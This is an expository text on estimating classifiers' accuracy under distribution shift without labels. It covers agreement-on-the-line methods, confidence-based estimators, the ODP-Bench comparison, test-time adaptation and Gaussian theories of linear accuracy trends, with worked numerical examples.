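On shifted data, the equality holds only sometimes. Jiang and colleagues tested it on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, by training on one style and testing on another. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, it held approximately for all twelve train-test pairs except photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. Baek and colleagues used OOD agreement directly as an estimate of OOD accuracy, and the estimates were off by an average of 6.7 percentage points on ImageNetV2 and 9.0 on the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS. Agreement can still help rank models where calibration fails, as *ODP-Bench* found on ImageNet-R, but a ranking doesn't give their accuracy.

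### From one dataset to two

Baek and colleagues compared how agreement and accuracy change between ID and OOD data, instead of asking whether the two are equal. They examined more than 20 shifts, mostly with the large collections of networks that Miller and colleagues had trained. An agreement plot is like an accuracy plot, also on the probit scale, except that each point represents a pair of networks.

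When the accuracies lay close to a line (an R² of at least 0.95), so did the agreements. For example, for ImageNet-pretrained networks tested on CIFAR-10 images with artificial spatter, R² was 0.96 for accuracy and 0.95 for agreement.

The two lines also had nearly the same slope and intercept. For the 50 networks behind the ImageNetV2 accuracy line, which has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, the agreement line was

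$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{V2}) = 0.972\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}) - 0.274$$

When the accuracies were scattered (an R² of 0.75 or less), the agreements were scattered too. The clearest case is Camelyon17-WILDS, where networks check tissue images for cancer and the OOD images come from a different hospital. R² was 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement. Agreements were also scattered on iWildCam. The thresholds of 0.95 and 0.75 are only convenient cut-offs, since the two lines move closer together gradually as R² rises.

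To check whether the slopes match, the team drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models for each of six shifts with a strong trend, and computed the difference between the accuracy slope and the agreement slope in each subset. The middle 95% of the differences included zero for all the shifts except CIFAR-10.2. This test is fairly lenient, because slopes fitted to ten models vary so much that a small real difference could easily go unnoticed. The size of the errors from using one line in place of the other is a better guide.

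### Why the match is surprising

The generalization disagreement equality does not explain the matching lines. It describes repeated runs of one network design, but these collections mix many designs of very different quality. A network with 95% accuracy and one with 60% can agree on at most 65% of the pictures, well below their average accuracy of 77.5%. Such pairs violate the equality but still fall on the agreement line, as do pairs of poor networks.

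Accuracy-on-the-line does not explain the match either, because it also holds for other kinds of model, whose agreements do not follow the same line as their accuracies. On CIFAR-10 with artificial fog, Baek and colleagues also tested random forests, nearest-neighbor classifiers, kernel support vector machines (which compare each new picture with stored examples), linear models and AdaBoost (which combines many simple classifiers). Their accuracies all fell on the same line as the neural networks'. When the researchers paired models of the same kind, the agreements often followed a line too, but only the neural networks' agreement line had the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. On some other shifts, including CIFAR-10.2, the agreement slope of random-feature models came close to the accuracy slope.

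Later work cast doubt on the idea that only neural networks show the match. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found matching lines for linear classifiers that take CLIP features as input instead of raw pixels. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) found the pattern even in linear classifiers on artificial data. In the mathematical model in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023), however, the lines have equal slopes but can have different intercepts.

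The CLIP experiments also showed that the models in a collection must differ enough for their agreement to follow the same line as their accuracy. Accuracy falls on shifted data, so agreement must fall too, which requires the models to make partly different mistakes there. Classifiers built on CLIP did so when each started from different random weights. When only the order or the selection of training images differed, they kept agreeing on shifted data. Their agreement line then lay too close to the diagonal, and an accuracy estimate based on it would be too high. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, any of these three differences was enough.

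### ALine-S

Baek and colleagues turned the match into two ways of estimating OOD accuracy. Both need several trained networks, a labeled ID validation set and unlabeled OOD pictures. The simpler one, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on the ID validation set.
2. For every pair of networks, measure the agreement on the ID pictures and on the OOD pictures.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line by least squares:

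$$\hat a, \hat b = \arg\min_{a,b} \sum_{i<j}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f_i,f_j)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f_i,f_j)) - b\right)^2$$

4. Put each network's ID accuracy into that line and convert the result back to a percentage:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f_i) = \Phi\left(\hat a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f_i)) + \hat b\right)$$

For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the probit is 0.842. Multiplying by 0.972 and subtracting 0.274 gives 0.544, and Φ(0.544) is about 0.71, so ALine-S predicts an accuracy of about 71% on ImageNetV2. The accuracy line, which requires labels to fit, gives about 69%.

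The two-point difference is nearly the same for other good networks, because the agreement line lies above the accuracy line throughout the usual range. ResNet-152, for example, scores 78.3% on ImageNet. The agreement line predicts 68.7% on ImageNetV2, and Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%. This error matters to someone who needs the actual accuracy, but it does not change which network looks best, because it raises every estimate by about the same amount.

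Before using the estimates, one can check whether the agreements lie on a line. If they are as scattered as on Camelyon17, there is no good reason to trust a line fitted to them. If they lie close to a line, that is evidence that the accuracies do too. When the accuracies follow an upward-sloping line, the network with the best ID accuracy is also the natural choice for the new data. The evidence comes from the shifts that Baek and colleagues examined, and no theorem rules out a new shift on which the agreements lie on a line and the accuracies do not.

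### ALine-D

ALine-S uses the OOD agreements only to fit the line, so two networks with the same ID accuracy always get the same estimate, even if one agrees much less with the other networks on the OOD images. ALine-D also uses each network's own agreements to estimate its OOD accuracy.

Write v_i for the probit of network i's ID accuracy and w_i for the probit of its unknown OOD accuracy. For a pair i and j, write u_ij for the probit of their ID agreement and u′_ij for the probit of their OOD agreement. If both networks lie on the accuracy line, so does their average:

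$$\tfrac12(w_i+w_j) = a\cdot\tfrac12(v_i+v_j) + b$$

By agreement-on-the-line, the pair's agreement obeys the same a and b:

$$u'_{ij} = a\,u_{ij} + b$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b:

$$\tfrac12(w_i+w_j) - u'_{ij} = a\left(\tfrac12(v_i+v_j) - u_{ij}\right)$$

The gap between average accuracy and agreement on OOD data is thus a times the same gap on ID data, where labels make it measurable. If the ID gap is zero, as the generalization disagreement equality would roughly have it, the OOD gap is zero as well. Moving the known agreement to the right gives the equation that ALine-D uses:

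$$\tfrac12 w_i + \tfrac12 w_j = u'_{ij} + \hat a\left(\tfrac12(v_i+v_j) - u_{ij}\right)$$

Everything on the right is measurable without OOD labels, with the slope â coming from the same fit as in ALine-S. (In the original algorithm listing, a bracket appears to be misplaced, so that one probit ends up inside another. Anyone implementing the method should use the equation.)

Each pair of networks supplies one equation, so two networks give one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough to solve for both. Three networks give three equations with a unique solution. With fifty networks there are 1,225 equations, which are generally not perfectly consistent, so ALine-D picks the values of w that fit them best by least squares. Applying Φ to each w then gives that network's estimated accuracy.

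### A worked example with three networks

All the numbers in this example are invented. Networks A, B and C have ID accuracies of 81.6%, 75.8% and 69.1%, which correspond to probits of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. Their agreements are as follows, with probits in brackets.

| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 84.1% (1.00) | 73.2% (0.62) |
| A and C | 78.8% (0.80) | 64.8% (0.38) |
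| B and C | 72.6% (0.60) | 60.3% (0.26) |

The least-squares line through the three pairs has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3. ALine-S applies it directly to the ID accuracies. For A, it gives 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.3 = 0.51 on the probit scale, which corresponds to an accuracy of 69.5%.

For ALine-D, the right-hand side of the equation has to be worked out for each pair:

$$\tfrac12(w_A+w_B) = 0.62 + 0.9\,(0.80-1.00) = 0.44$$

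$$\tfrac12(w_A+w_C) = 0.38 + 0.9\,(0.70-0.80) = 0.29$$

$$\tfrac12(w_B+w_C) = 0.26 + 0.9\,(0.60-0.60) = 0.26$$

Adding the equations for A's two pairs and subtracting the equation for B and C gives w_A = 0.44 + 0.29 − 0.26 = 0.47. In the same way, w_B = 0.41 and w_C = 0.11.

| Network | ID accuracy (%) | ALine-S estimate (%) | ALine-D estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.6 | 69.5 | 68.1 |
| B | 75.8 | 62.9 | 65.9 |
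| C | 69.1 | 56.0 | 54.4 |

ALine-D raises B's estimate by three points because both pairs that include B agree slightly more on the new pictures than the line predicts. It lowers the estimates for A and C because those two classifiers agree less with each other than the line predicts.

The same thing happens with any number of networks. Let e_ij be the vertical distance of a pair's point above the fitted agreement line. With n networks and all pairs included, a little algebra turns the ALine-D solution into

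$$w_i = \hat a\,v_i + \hat b + \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_{j\ne i} e_{ij}$$

The first two terms are the ALine-S estimate, and the last corrects for how far network i's pairs lie above or below the line. If every pair lies on the line, ALine-S and ALine-D give identical results. The corrections add up to zero over all the networks, because the distances from a least-squares line do. ALine-D can therefore change the networks' estimates relative to one another, but it cannot correct for an agreement line that is too high for all of them.

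### The original results

Baek and colleagues compared the estimates with the networks' true OOD accuracies. The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points. Its last column shows the error from using OOD agreement itself as the estimate.

| Shifted test set | ALine-S | ALine-D | Agreement itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 5.42 |
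| ImageNetV2 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.75 | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 1.97 | 1.32 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10-C, saturation | 0.77 | 0.41 | 4.14 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | 1.44 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1-WILDS (images of cells) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS (tissue images) | 8.31 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife cameras) | 6.01 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

On the first eight test sets, where the accuracies follow a line, ALine-D is off by no more than about two points except on CIFAR-10.2. CIFAR-10.2 is also the only shift where the slopes didn't match in the subset test, so a mismatch between the lines probably caused the larger error. On ImageNetV2, the distance between the two lines is enough to explain the error of about two points. ALine-D barely improves on ALine-S for either of these test sets, as expected if the agreement line is off in the same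 direction for most networks.

The improvement is largest on Camelyon17, where the agreements are most scattered and the corrections are therefore large, but the average error there is still 5.47 points, which is too big for many purposes. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, the scattered agreements are at least a warning that the estimates may be unreliable. Baek and colleagues consider this warning the main advantage over rival estimators, one of which was more accurate on ImageNetV2.

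The method also works outside image classification. The team tested 99 language models that answer questions about a text, using Amazon reviews instead of Wikipedia articles. They replaced accuracy with F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers. R² was 0.89 for the F1 scores and 0.94 for the corresponding agreements, and ALine-D's estimates were off by 2.8 points on average.

### Getting by with fewer networks

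Few people outside research have 50 or 400 trained networks for one task, so Baek and colleagues repeated the estimates with random subsets of their collections. On ImageNetV2, the average error was about 2.5 points with the smallest subsets and fell slowly as they added networks. On artificial fog, it was below 1.8 points even with the smallest subsets, and adding networks did not reduce it. On CIFAR-10.1, the error was large with very small subsets but fell quickly as they added networks. They conclude that fewer than 15 networks are enough when agreement-on-the-line holds.

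Using networks of different designs improved the estimates on some shifts but not others. On CIFAR-10.1 and fog, twenty networks of varied design gave better estimates than twenty of a single design. On FMoW-WILDS, ten networks of one design gave better estimates than ten varied ones.

It takes less computation to train one network and save copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. For CIFAR-10, Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 150 passes through the data and saved it every five passes. For ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 and saved its predictions after every pass. They then treated the checkpoints as separate networks and computed the agreement between every pair.

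Agreement between checkpoints of one network gave a line close to the accuracy line, even though the checkpoints share most of their training history and might be expected to agree too much. ALine-D estimated the checkpoints' accuracies with an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, compared with 1.11 and 2.06 for the collections of separately trained networks. These averages include early checkpoints with low accuracy, so the error for the finished network could be larger or smaller. For someone with a single network and no OOD labels, using checkpoints requires little more than storage and the time to run each one on the new pictures.

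## How well do label-free estimates work in practice?

The agreement methods need several networks trained for the same task. Most other methods need only one, because they use its confidence, which is the highest probability it gives any class for an image. If the probabilities were reliable, average confidence would equal accuracy. But networks tend to be overconfident on shifted images, so average confidence usually overestimates accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant tuned on labeled ID data, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

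### Difference of confidences and ATC

Difference of confidences (DoC), a method that Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the known ID accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} - (\mathrm{conf}_{\mathrm{ID}} - \mathrm{conf}_{\mathrm{OOD}})$$

It assumes that accuracy falls by one point for every point of confidence lost.

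Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts confident answers instead of averaging them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a threshold t on labeled ID pictures so that the share of pictures scoring below t equals the error rate:

$$P_{\mathrm{ID}}[s(x) < t] = 1 - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = P_{\mathrm{OOD}}[s(x) \ge t]$$

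The score s(x) is either the confidence or the negative entropy, Σ p_j log p_j, which uses the probabilities of all classes. ATC's estimate is accurate as long as the number of answers above the threshold still matches the number of right answers after the shift, even if some answers above the threshold are wrong.

Suppose a network has an ID accuracy of 80%, and its average confidence is 85% on ID images and 75% on shifted ones. Average confidence estimates its OOD accuracy at 75%, and DoC estimates it at 70%. If 20% of the ID images and 35% of the shifted images score below 0.62, ATC estimates the OOD accuracy at 65%.

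### Confidence optimal transport

Confidence ignores how often the network gives each label. If half of the ID pictures show cats but the network calls 80% of the new pictures cats, then either the share of cats has changed or many answers are wrong. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, assume that the shares have not changed. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), takes one label per picture, in the ID proportions, and assigns the labels to the pictures as cheaply as possible. The cost of an assignment is one minus the probability that the network gave to the assigned label, and the average cost is the estimated error:

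$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = \min_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - p_{\pi(i)}(x_i)\right)$$

Here π(i) is the label assigned to picture i.

Suppose a network labels eight of ten pictures "cat" and two "dog", each with 90% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 10%. COT has five labels of each kind to assign, so three of the pictures the network called "cat" must be assigned "dog". Those three add 0.9 each to the total and the other seven add 0.1 each, which gives an estimated error of 34%. This is much closer to the truth if half of the animals really are cats, because at least three of the ten answers must then be wrong, but it can be far too pessimistic if eight of them are cats.

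A few very high transport costs can distort the average, so Lu and colleagues also propose COTT, a variant that uses a threshold. It sets the threshold using ID costs, as ATC does with confidence, and counts the OOD costs above it.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that unlabeled pictures alone cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy, even for someone who knows the ID distribution perfectly and knows exactly how often each picture occurs in the new data. Determining it also requires an assumption about the shift strong enough to fix the probability of each label given the picture.

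An invented example shows the problem. A classifier looks only at an animal's ears and answers "cat" if they are pointed. In the ID data, half of the animals are cats, and 90% of the cats and 40% of the dogs have pointed ears, so its accuracy is 75%. In the new data, the share of animals with pointed ears has risen from 65% to 80%. There are at least two possible explanations:

- There are more cats, but cats and dogs look the same as before (label shift). Cats must then make up 80% of the animals, and accuracy rises to 84%.
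- Pointed ears are more common, but they indicate a cat exactly as reliably as before (covariate shift in the strict sense). Accuracy then falls to about 73%.

The unlabeled data are the same in both cases, so a method that is right in one must be wrong in the other. Garg and colleagues showed in a simple mathematical model that ATC's estimate stays correct when a misleading cue becomes more or less common, but is too high when the range of the reliable cue shrinks.

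### Errors in percentage points

Lu and colleagues compared the methods after temperature scaling. The table shows the average absolute error of the estimates in percentage points. "Disagreement" uses the disagreement between two networks as the estimated error, without fitting a line.

| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC (entropy) | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
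| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.3 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 31.4 | 30.5 | 23.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 9.4 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

ATC and COTT are accurate enough to be useful on the corruptions and on ImageNet's natural shifts. All of the methods do badly on Nonliving-26, where the test pictures show subtypes missing from the training data, as if a network had been trained to recognize dogs using only golden retrievers and then tested on huskies. On some of these shifts, ATC estimated an error of around 10% when the true error was close to 100%.

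COTT's estimates are less accurate when the proportions of the classes change. On a set of online comments with different shares of toxic comments, its estimate was off by 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for plain average confidence.

### Ranking networks or estimating their accuracy

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, separate two tasks. Someone who already has a network wants to know how accurate it will be on each of several new datasets. Someone choosing among many networks wants to know which will do best on one new dataset. Percentage-point error suits the first task, while the second needs only the right order, which Spearman's rank correlation measures:

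$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here d_i is the difference between network i's estimated and true rank among n networks. The result is 1 if the estimated order matches the true order, −1 if it is reversed, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

The two measures can disagree completely. If three networks have true accuracies of 60%, 65% and 70%, estimates of 80%, 85% and 90% give a rank correlation of 1, although each is 20 points too high. If the true accuracies are 70.0%, 70.5% and 71.0%, estimates of 71.0%, 70.5% and 70.0% give a rank correlation of −1, although none is off by more than a point. A hospital deciding whether a network is safe to use needs the percentage, so estimates that rank networks perfectly could still mislead it badly.

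### ODP-Bench

*ODP-Bench*, published in October 2025, is the broadest comparison of these methods. It covers 1,444 trained models, 29 shifted datasets (27 of images and two of text) and ten methods. The ImageNet tests use 109 networks from a public library. The shifts include corruptions, artistic styles, new backgrounds, new camera locations, other hospitals and different groups of people. The benchmark scores each method by rank correlation across models of different designs. This is harder than ranking versions of a single design, which is what several earlier papers did.

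The table gives results for six methods on some of the datasets. Neighborhood invariance measures how often slightly altered copies of a picture get the same label. The last row is a count from the published scores, using the benchmark's cut-off of 0.7 for an effective method.

| Shifted test set | Agreement | ATC | COTT | Neighborhood invariance | COT | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.845 | 0.357 | 0.958 |
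| ObjectNet | 0.973 | 0.794 | 0.845 | 0.875 | 0.706 | 0.640 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 only | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 0.790 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.926 | 0.742 | 0.885 | 0.859 | 0.404 | 0.338 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.197 | 0.503 | 0.530 | 0.818 | 0.122 | 0.208 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.859 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.299 | 0.681 | 0.172 |
| iWildCam | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0.618 | 0.540 | 0.190 | 0.341 |
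| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.668 | −0.513 | 0.796 | −0.506 |
| Waterbirds | 0.473 | 0.219 | −0.883 | −0.194 | −0.960 | 0.825 |
| CelebA | 0.162 | 0.392 | −0.825 | 0.027 | −0.922 | 0.369 |
| CheXpert | −0.530 | 0.052 | −0.853 | −0.786 | −0.786 | −0.752 |
| **Datasets above 0.7** | **20 of 29** | **19 of 29** | **18 of 29** | **15 of 27** | **7 of 29** | **5 of 29** |

Agreement is best or tied for best on four of the five ImageNet test sets in the table, but it has no clear lead overall. It averages 0.67 over all 29 datasets, while ATC, which needs only one network, averages 0.68. The remaining four methods (nuclear norm, MaNo, dispersion score and meta-distribution energy) each score above 0.7 on at most seven datasets. The nuclear norm is large when a network's answers are confident and spread over many classes. Deng and colleagues found it the most reliable measure in their tests,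 so the ranking clearly depends on the choice of models and datasets.

Agreement's low score on ImageNet-A is a real shortcoming, even though most networks do very badly there. Neighborhood invariance reaches 0.818 on the same networks, so their order can be estimated. On Camelyon17, where accuracies don't follow a line, ranking by agreement tends to place the worse networks higher.

*ODP-Bench* doesn't compare the high scores with the score from ranking networks by ID accuracy alone. Where accuracies follow a rising line, that ranking is already nearly right, and ALine-S gives exactly the same ranking whenever its fitted slope is positive. A score of 0.996 on ImageNetV2 therefore doesn't show that agreement is better than ID accuracy for choosing a network.

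### Spurious correlations

The lowest scores come from Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert. In each, the training labels correlate with an irrelevant feature, and the test pictures come from a group in which that correlation doesn't hold. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognize blond hair. Most blond people in the training pictures are women, but the test set consists of 180 pictures of blond men. Networks tend to label these men "not blond" with high confidence, so low confidence no longer signals an error. Networks that learned the same shortcut can also agree on the wrong answer.

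COT and COTT have a further problem on CelebA, where every test image has the same correct label, so the class proportions are very different from those in the ID data. A perfect network would label every image "blond", and COT would estimate a high error for it because it never predicted "not blond". This probably explains why COT's ranking is almost exactly reversed.

To check whether testing on a narrow group is enough to cause the failure, the benchmark's team scored five methods separately on each of the seven classes of PACS. Agreement scored between 0.68 and 0.92, and ATC between 0.74 and 0.88. The team therefore blames the spurious correlations rather than the narrow test groups. That is plausible, but the evidence from the three difficult datasets is thin because each has only 30 networks (six combinations of design and pretraining, with five random seeds each). An isolated success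 such as DoC's 0.825 on Waterbirds therefore deserves little weight.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

A foundation model is a large network, such as CLIP, that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* showed in experiments with CLIP that the agreement line of adapted copies reliably matches their accuracy line only when the copies' final layers start from different random weights.

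The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on how the copies differ. For classifiers built on CLIP and tested on CIFAR-10-C, ALine-D's average error was 14.6% of the true accuracy when the final layers started from different random weights. It was 37.0% when only the order of the training data differed, and 35.9% when each classifier trained on a different tenth of the data. (An error of 10% on a true accuracy of 50% is five percentage points.) Language models showed the same pattern on questions about Reddit posts, with errors of 3.5%, 9.6% and 13.9%, in the same order. The source of variety mattered less when training updated the whole network instead of only the final layer.

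With suitably varied models, the agreement methods usually beat the confidence methods. In one test on clip art, ALine-S had a relative error of 11.7% and ATC had 33.8%. On ImageNetV2, however, ATC did better, with 3.0% against 8.4% for ALine-S. Agreement could not reliably predict the accuracy of foundation models used without fine-tuning.

### Test-time adaptation

Another option is to change the networks so that they follow a line. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using unlabeled pictures from the new source. One such method, TENT, updates the layers that rescale the network's internal signals. It uses the new pictures' statistics and pushes the network toward more certain answers.

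In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy and agreement each follow a line more closely after adaptation, even on shifts where the linear trends had failed. On Camelyon17, R² rose from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. Recovered accuracy alone does not explain the closer fit, because on ImageNet images with shot noise, the points lay close to a line even though accuracy after adaptation was still about 40 points below ID accuracy.

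The next table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points.

| Shift | ALine-D, before | ALine-D, after TENT | ATC, before | ATC, after TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5.87 | 0.77 | 8.31 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 7.22 | 0.88 | 5.05 | 6.60 |
| ImageNet-C | 5.95 | 4.57 | 3.95 | 5.98 |
| Camelyon17 | 13.46 | 2.27 | 14.91 | 3.00 |
| iWildCam | 2.82 | 2.96 | 7.12 | 5.44 |

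The gains are large on three of the five shifts, small on ImageNet-C and absent on iWildCam. The "after" columns also describe the adapted networks, so they don't measure the accuracy of the originals. That is often acceptable, because adaptation usually makes the networks more accurate too. On Camelyon17, for example, TENT cut the error rate from 34% to 14%.

Adaptation methods have settings, such as the learning rate, that must be tuned without OOD labels. Networks adapted with different settings mostly fell on one line, so Kim and colleagues chose the setting with the best ID accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, the chosen network was on average 0.4 points less accurate than the best one. The rule failed for learning rates on ImageNet-C, where the gap was 9.7 points, because networks adapted with very small learning rates did not fall on the line. The linear trend was also weaker for a method that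 adapts only the final classifier.

### Estimates guided by a foundation model

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, propose FRAP, which uses CLIP or a similar model, SigLIP, to classify the same unlabeled pictures as the network under test. FRAP rescales the second model's probabilities to resemble the network's, then averages the two sets, giving more weight to the more confident model on each picture. It uses this average in place of the missing labels, scoring each picture by how closely the network's own probabilities match it. An ATC-style threshold then turns the scores into an estimated error.

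Over 18 groups of tests, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.53 percentage points, compared with 6.72 for COTT and 8.45 for ATC. FRAP with CLIP was the best method on only six of the 18 groups. With SigLIP, FRAP's average error was 7.32 points, although a fixed rescaling lowered it to 5.65.

When the researchers replaced the foundation model's output with random probabilities, the average error was 8.10, still slightly better than ATC's. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the network's own confidence and the threshold. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an average error of 10.32. The comparison did not include ALine.

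### STAMP

All of these methods need pictures from the new source. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, rank networks before any such pictures exist. They take pairs of ID pictures from the same class and pairs from different classes, and measure the squared distance between the network's two lists of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance within same-class pairs}}{\text{average distance within different-class pairs}}$$

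A score near 1 means the network's outputs are almost identical for different pictures of the same class, and a score of 0 means its outputs are as far apart within a class as between classes.

Across 27 ImageNet networks, STAMP's rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.984 on ObjectNet, 0.928 on ImageNet-A, 0.911 on ImageNet-R and 0.905 on ImageNet-C. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations were 0.949, 0.755, 0.700 and 0.662, so STAMP adds information beyond ID accuracy on these networks. These correlations are not directly comparable with those in *ODP-Bench*, which uses other networks.

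The result was weaker on chest X-rays, where the same-class pairs were successive images of one patient. Over 44 models and four outside datasets, STAMP's average rank correlation was 0.715, compared with 0.380 for ATC and 0.320 for agreement. But ranking the models by their ordinary ID score, which requires ID labels, gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.727.

STAMP gives each network a score, not an estimated accuracy percentage. It never uses the new images, so a network's score is the same for every shift. The method can work only where the same networks do best on every shift, and it cannot identify a new dataset that is an exception.

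### Does a straight agreement plot make the estimate safe?

A scattered agreement plot is a good reason to reject an estimate. The study of foundation models therefore excludes shifts where the R² of the agreement line is 0.95 or lower. This rule requires no OOD labels, and it removes Camelyon17, iWildCam and a few corruptions.

A scattered agreement plot is better evidence that the estimates are wrong than a straight one is that they are right, because the agreements can follow a tight line that differs from the accuracy line. CLIP classifiers that differed only in the order or selection of their training data had strongly linear agreements, but the estimation errors were more than twice as large as with random final layers. ImageNet-C passed the R² rule for most corruptions, but the relative error was still about 15%.

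Garg and colleagues' proof implies that no refinement of the plot can close this gap. In the example with the ears, the unlabeled data are the same whether accuracy rises to 84% or falls to 73%, so any agreement plot would be the same too. The foundation-model study advises against relying on agreement alone. The obvious check is to label a small random sample of the new pictures. With 400 labels, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about five points either way, whatever the shift.

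## Why would the accuracies fall on a line?

Estimating accuracy from agreement relies on a linear trend that no general theorem guarantees. Several theories show how such a trend can arise, but each replaces real photographs or real networks with something simpler.

Recht and colleagues proposed an early one in 2019, in which every image has a hardness and every model has a skill. Suppose that hardness in a dataset is normally distributed with mean h and standard deviation v, and that a model of skill s is right when s exceeds the image's hardness plus some standard normal noise. Its accuracy is then

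$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-h}{\sqrt{1+v^2}}\right)$$

In this theory, the probit of a model's accuracy on any dataset is a linear function of its skill, so the probits on two datasets are linear functions of each other. Miller and colleagues object that nobody knows what hardness corresponds to in real images. The theory also assumes that a single number captures everything relevant about a model, which is what most needs explaining.

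### A Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues start from a description of the data instead. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each picture x is a list of d numbers, equal to yμ plus random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. The classes form two round clouds centered on μ and −μ. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and answers with the sign of θ·x. The shift changes the class mean and the noise:

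$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

Here α rescales the mean, γ rescales the noise, and Δ is a random direction of length 1 along which the mean moves by β. The theorem is that, for a classifier that does not depend on Δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

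So the accuracies lie near a line of slope α/γ on the probit scale, and their deviation from it shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension.

The proof is short. The classifier is right when y(θ·x) is positive. This quantity is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, so

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma}$$

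Putting in the shifted mean and noise gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The last term is the deviation from the line. It contains the dot product of two vectors of length 1, one of which points in a random direction. When the dimension d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so the dot product is typically about 1/√d.

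Miller and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.032. The typical deviation is then 0.05 on the probit scale, or less than two percentage points for a classifier that falls from 80% to 72%. With 1,000 dimensions it would be 0.5, and the line would be hard to see. In the simulation, logistic and ridge regression followed the predicted line, as did nearest neighbors and random forests, which the theorem does not cover.

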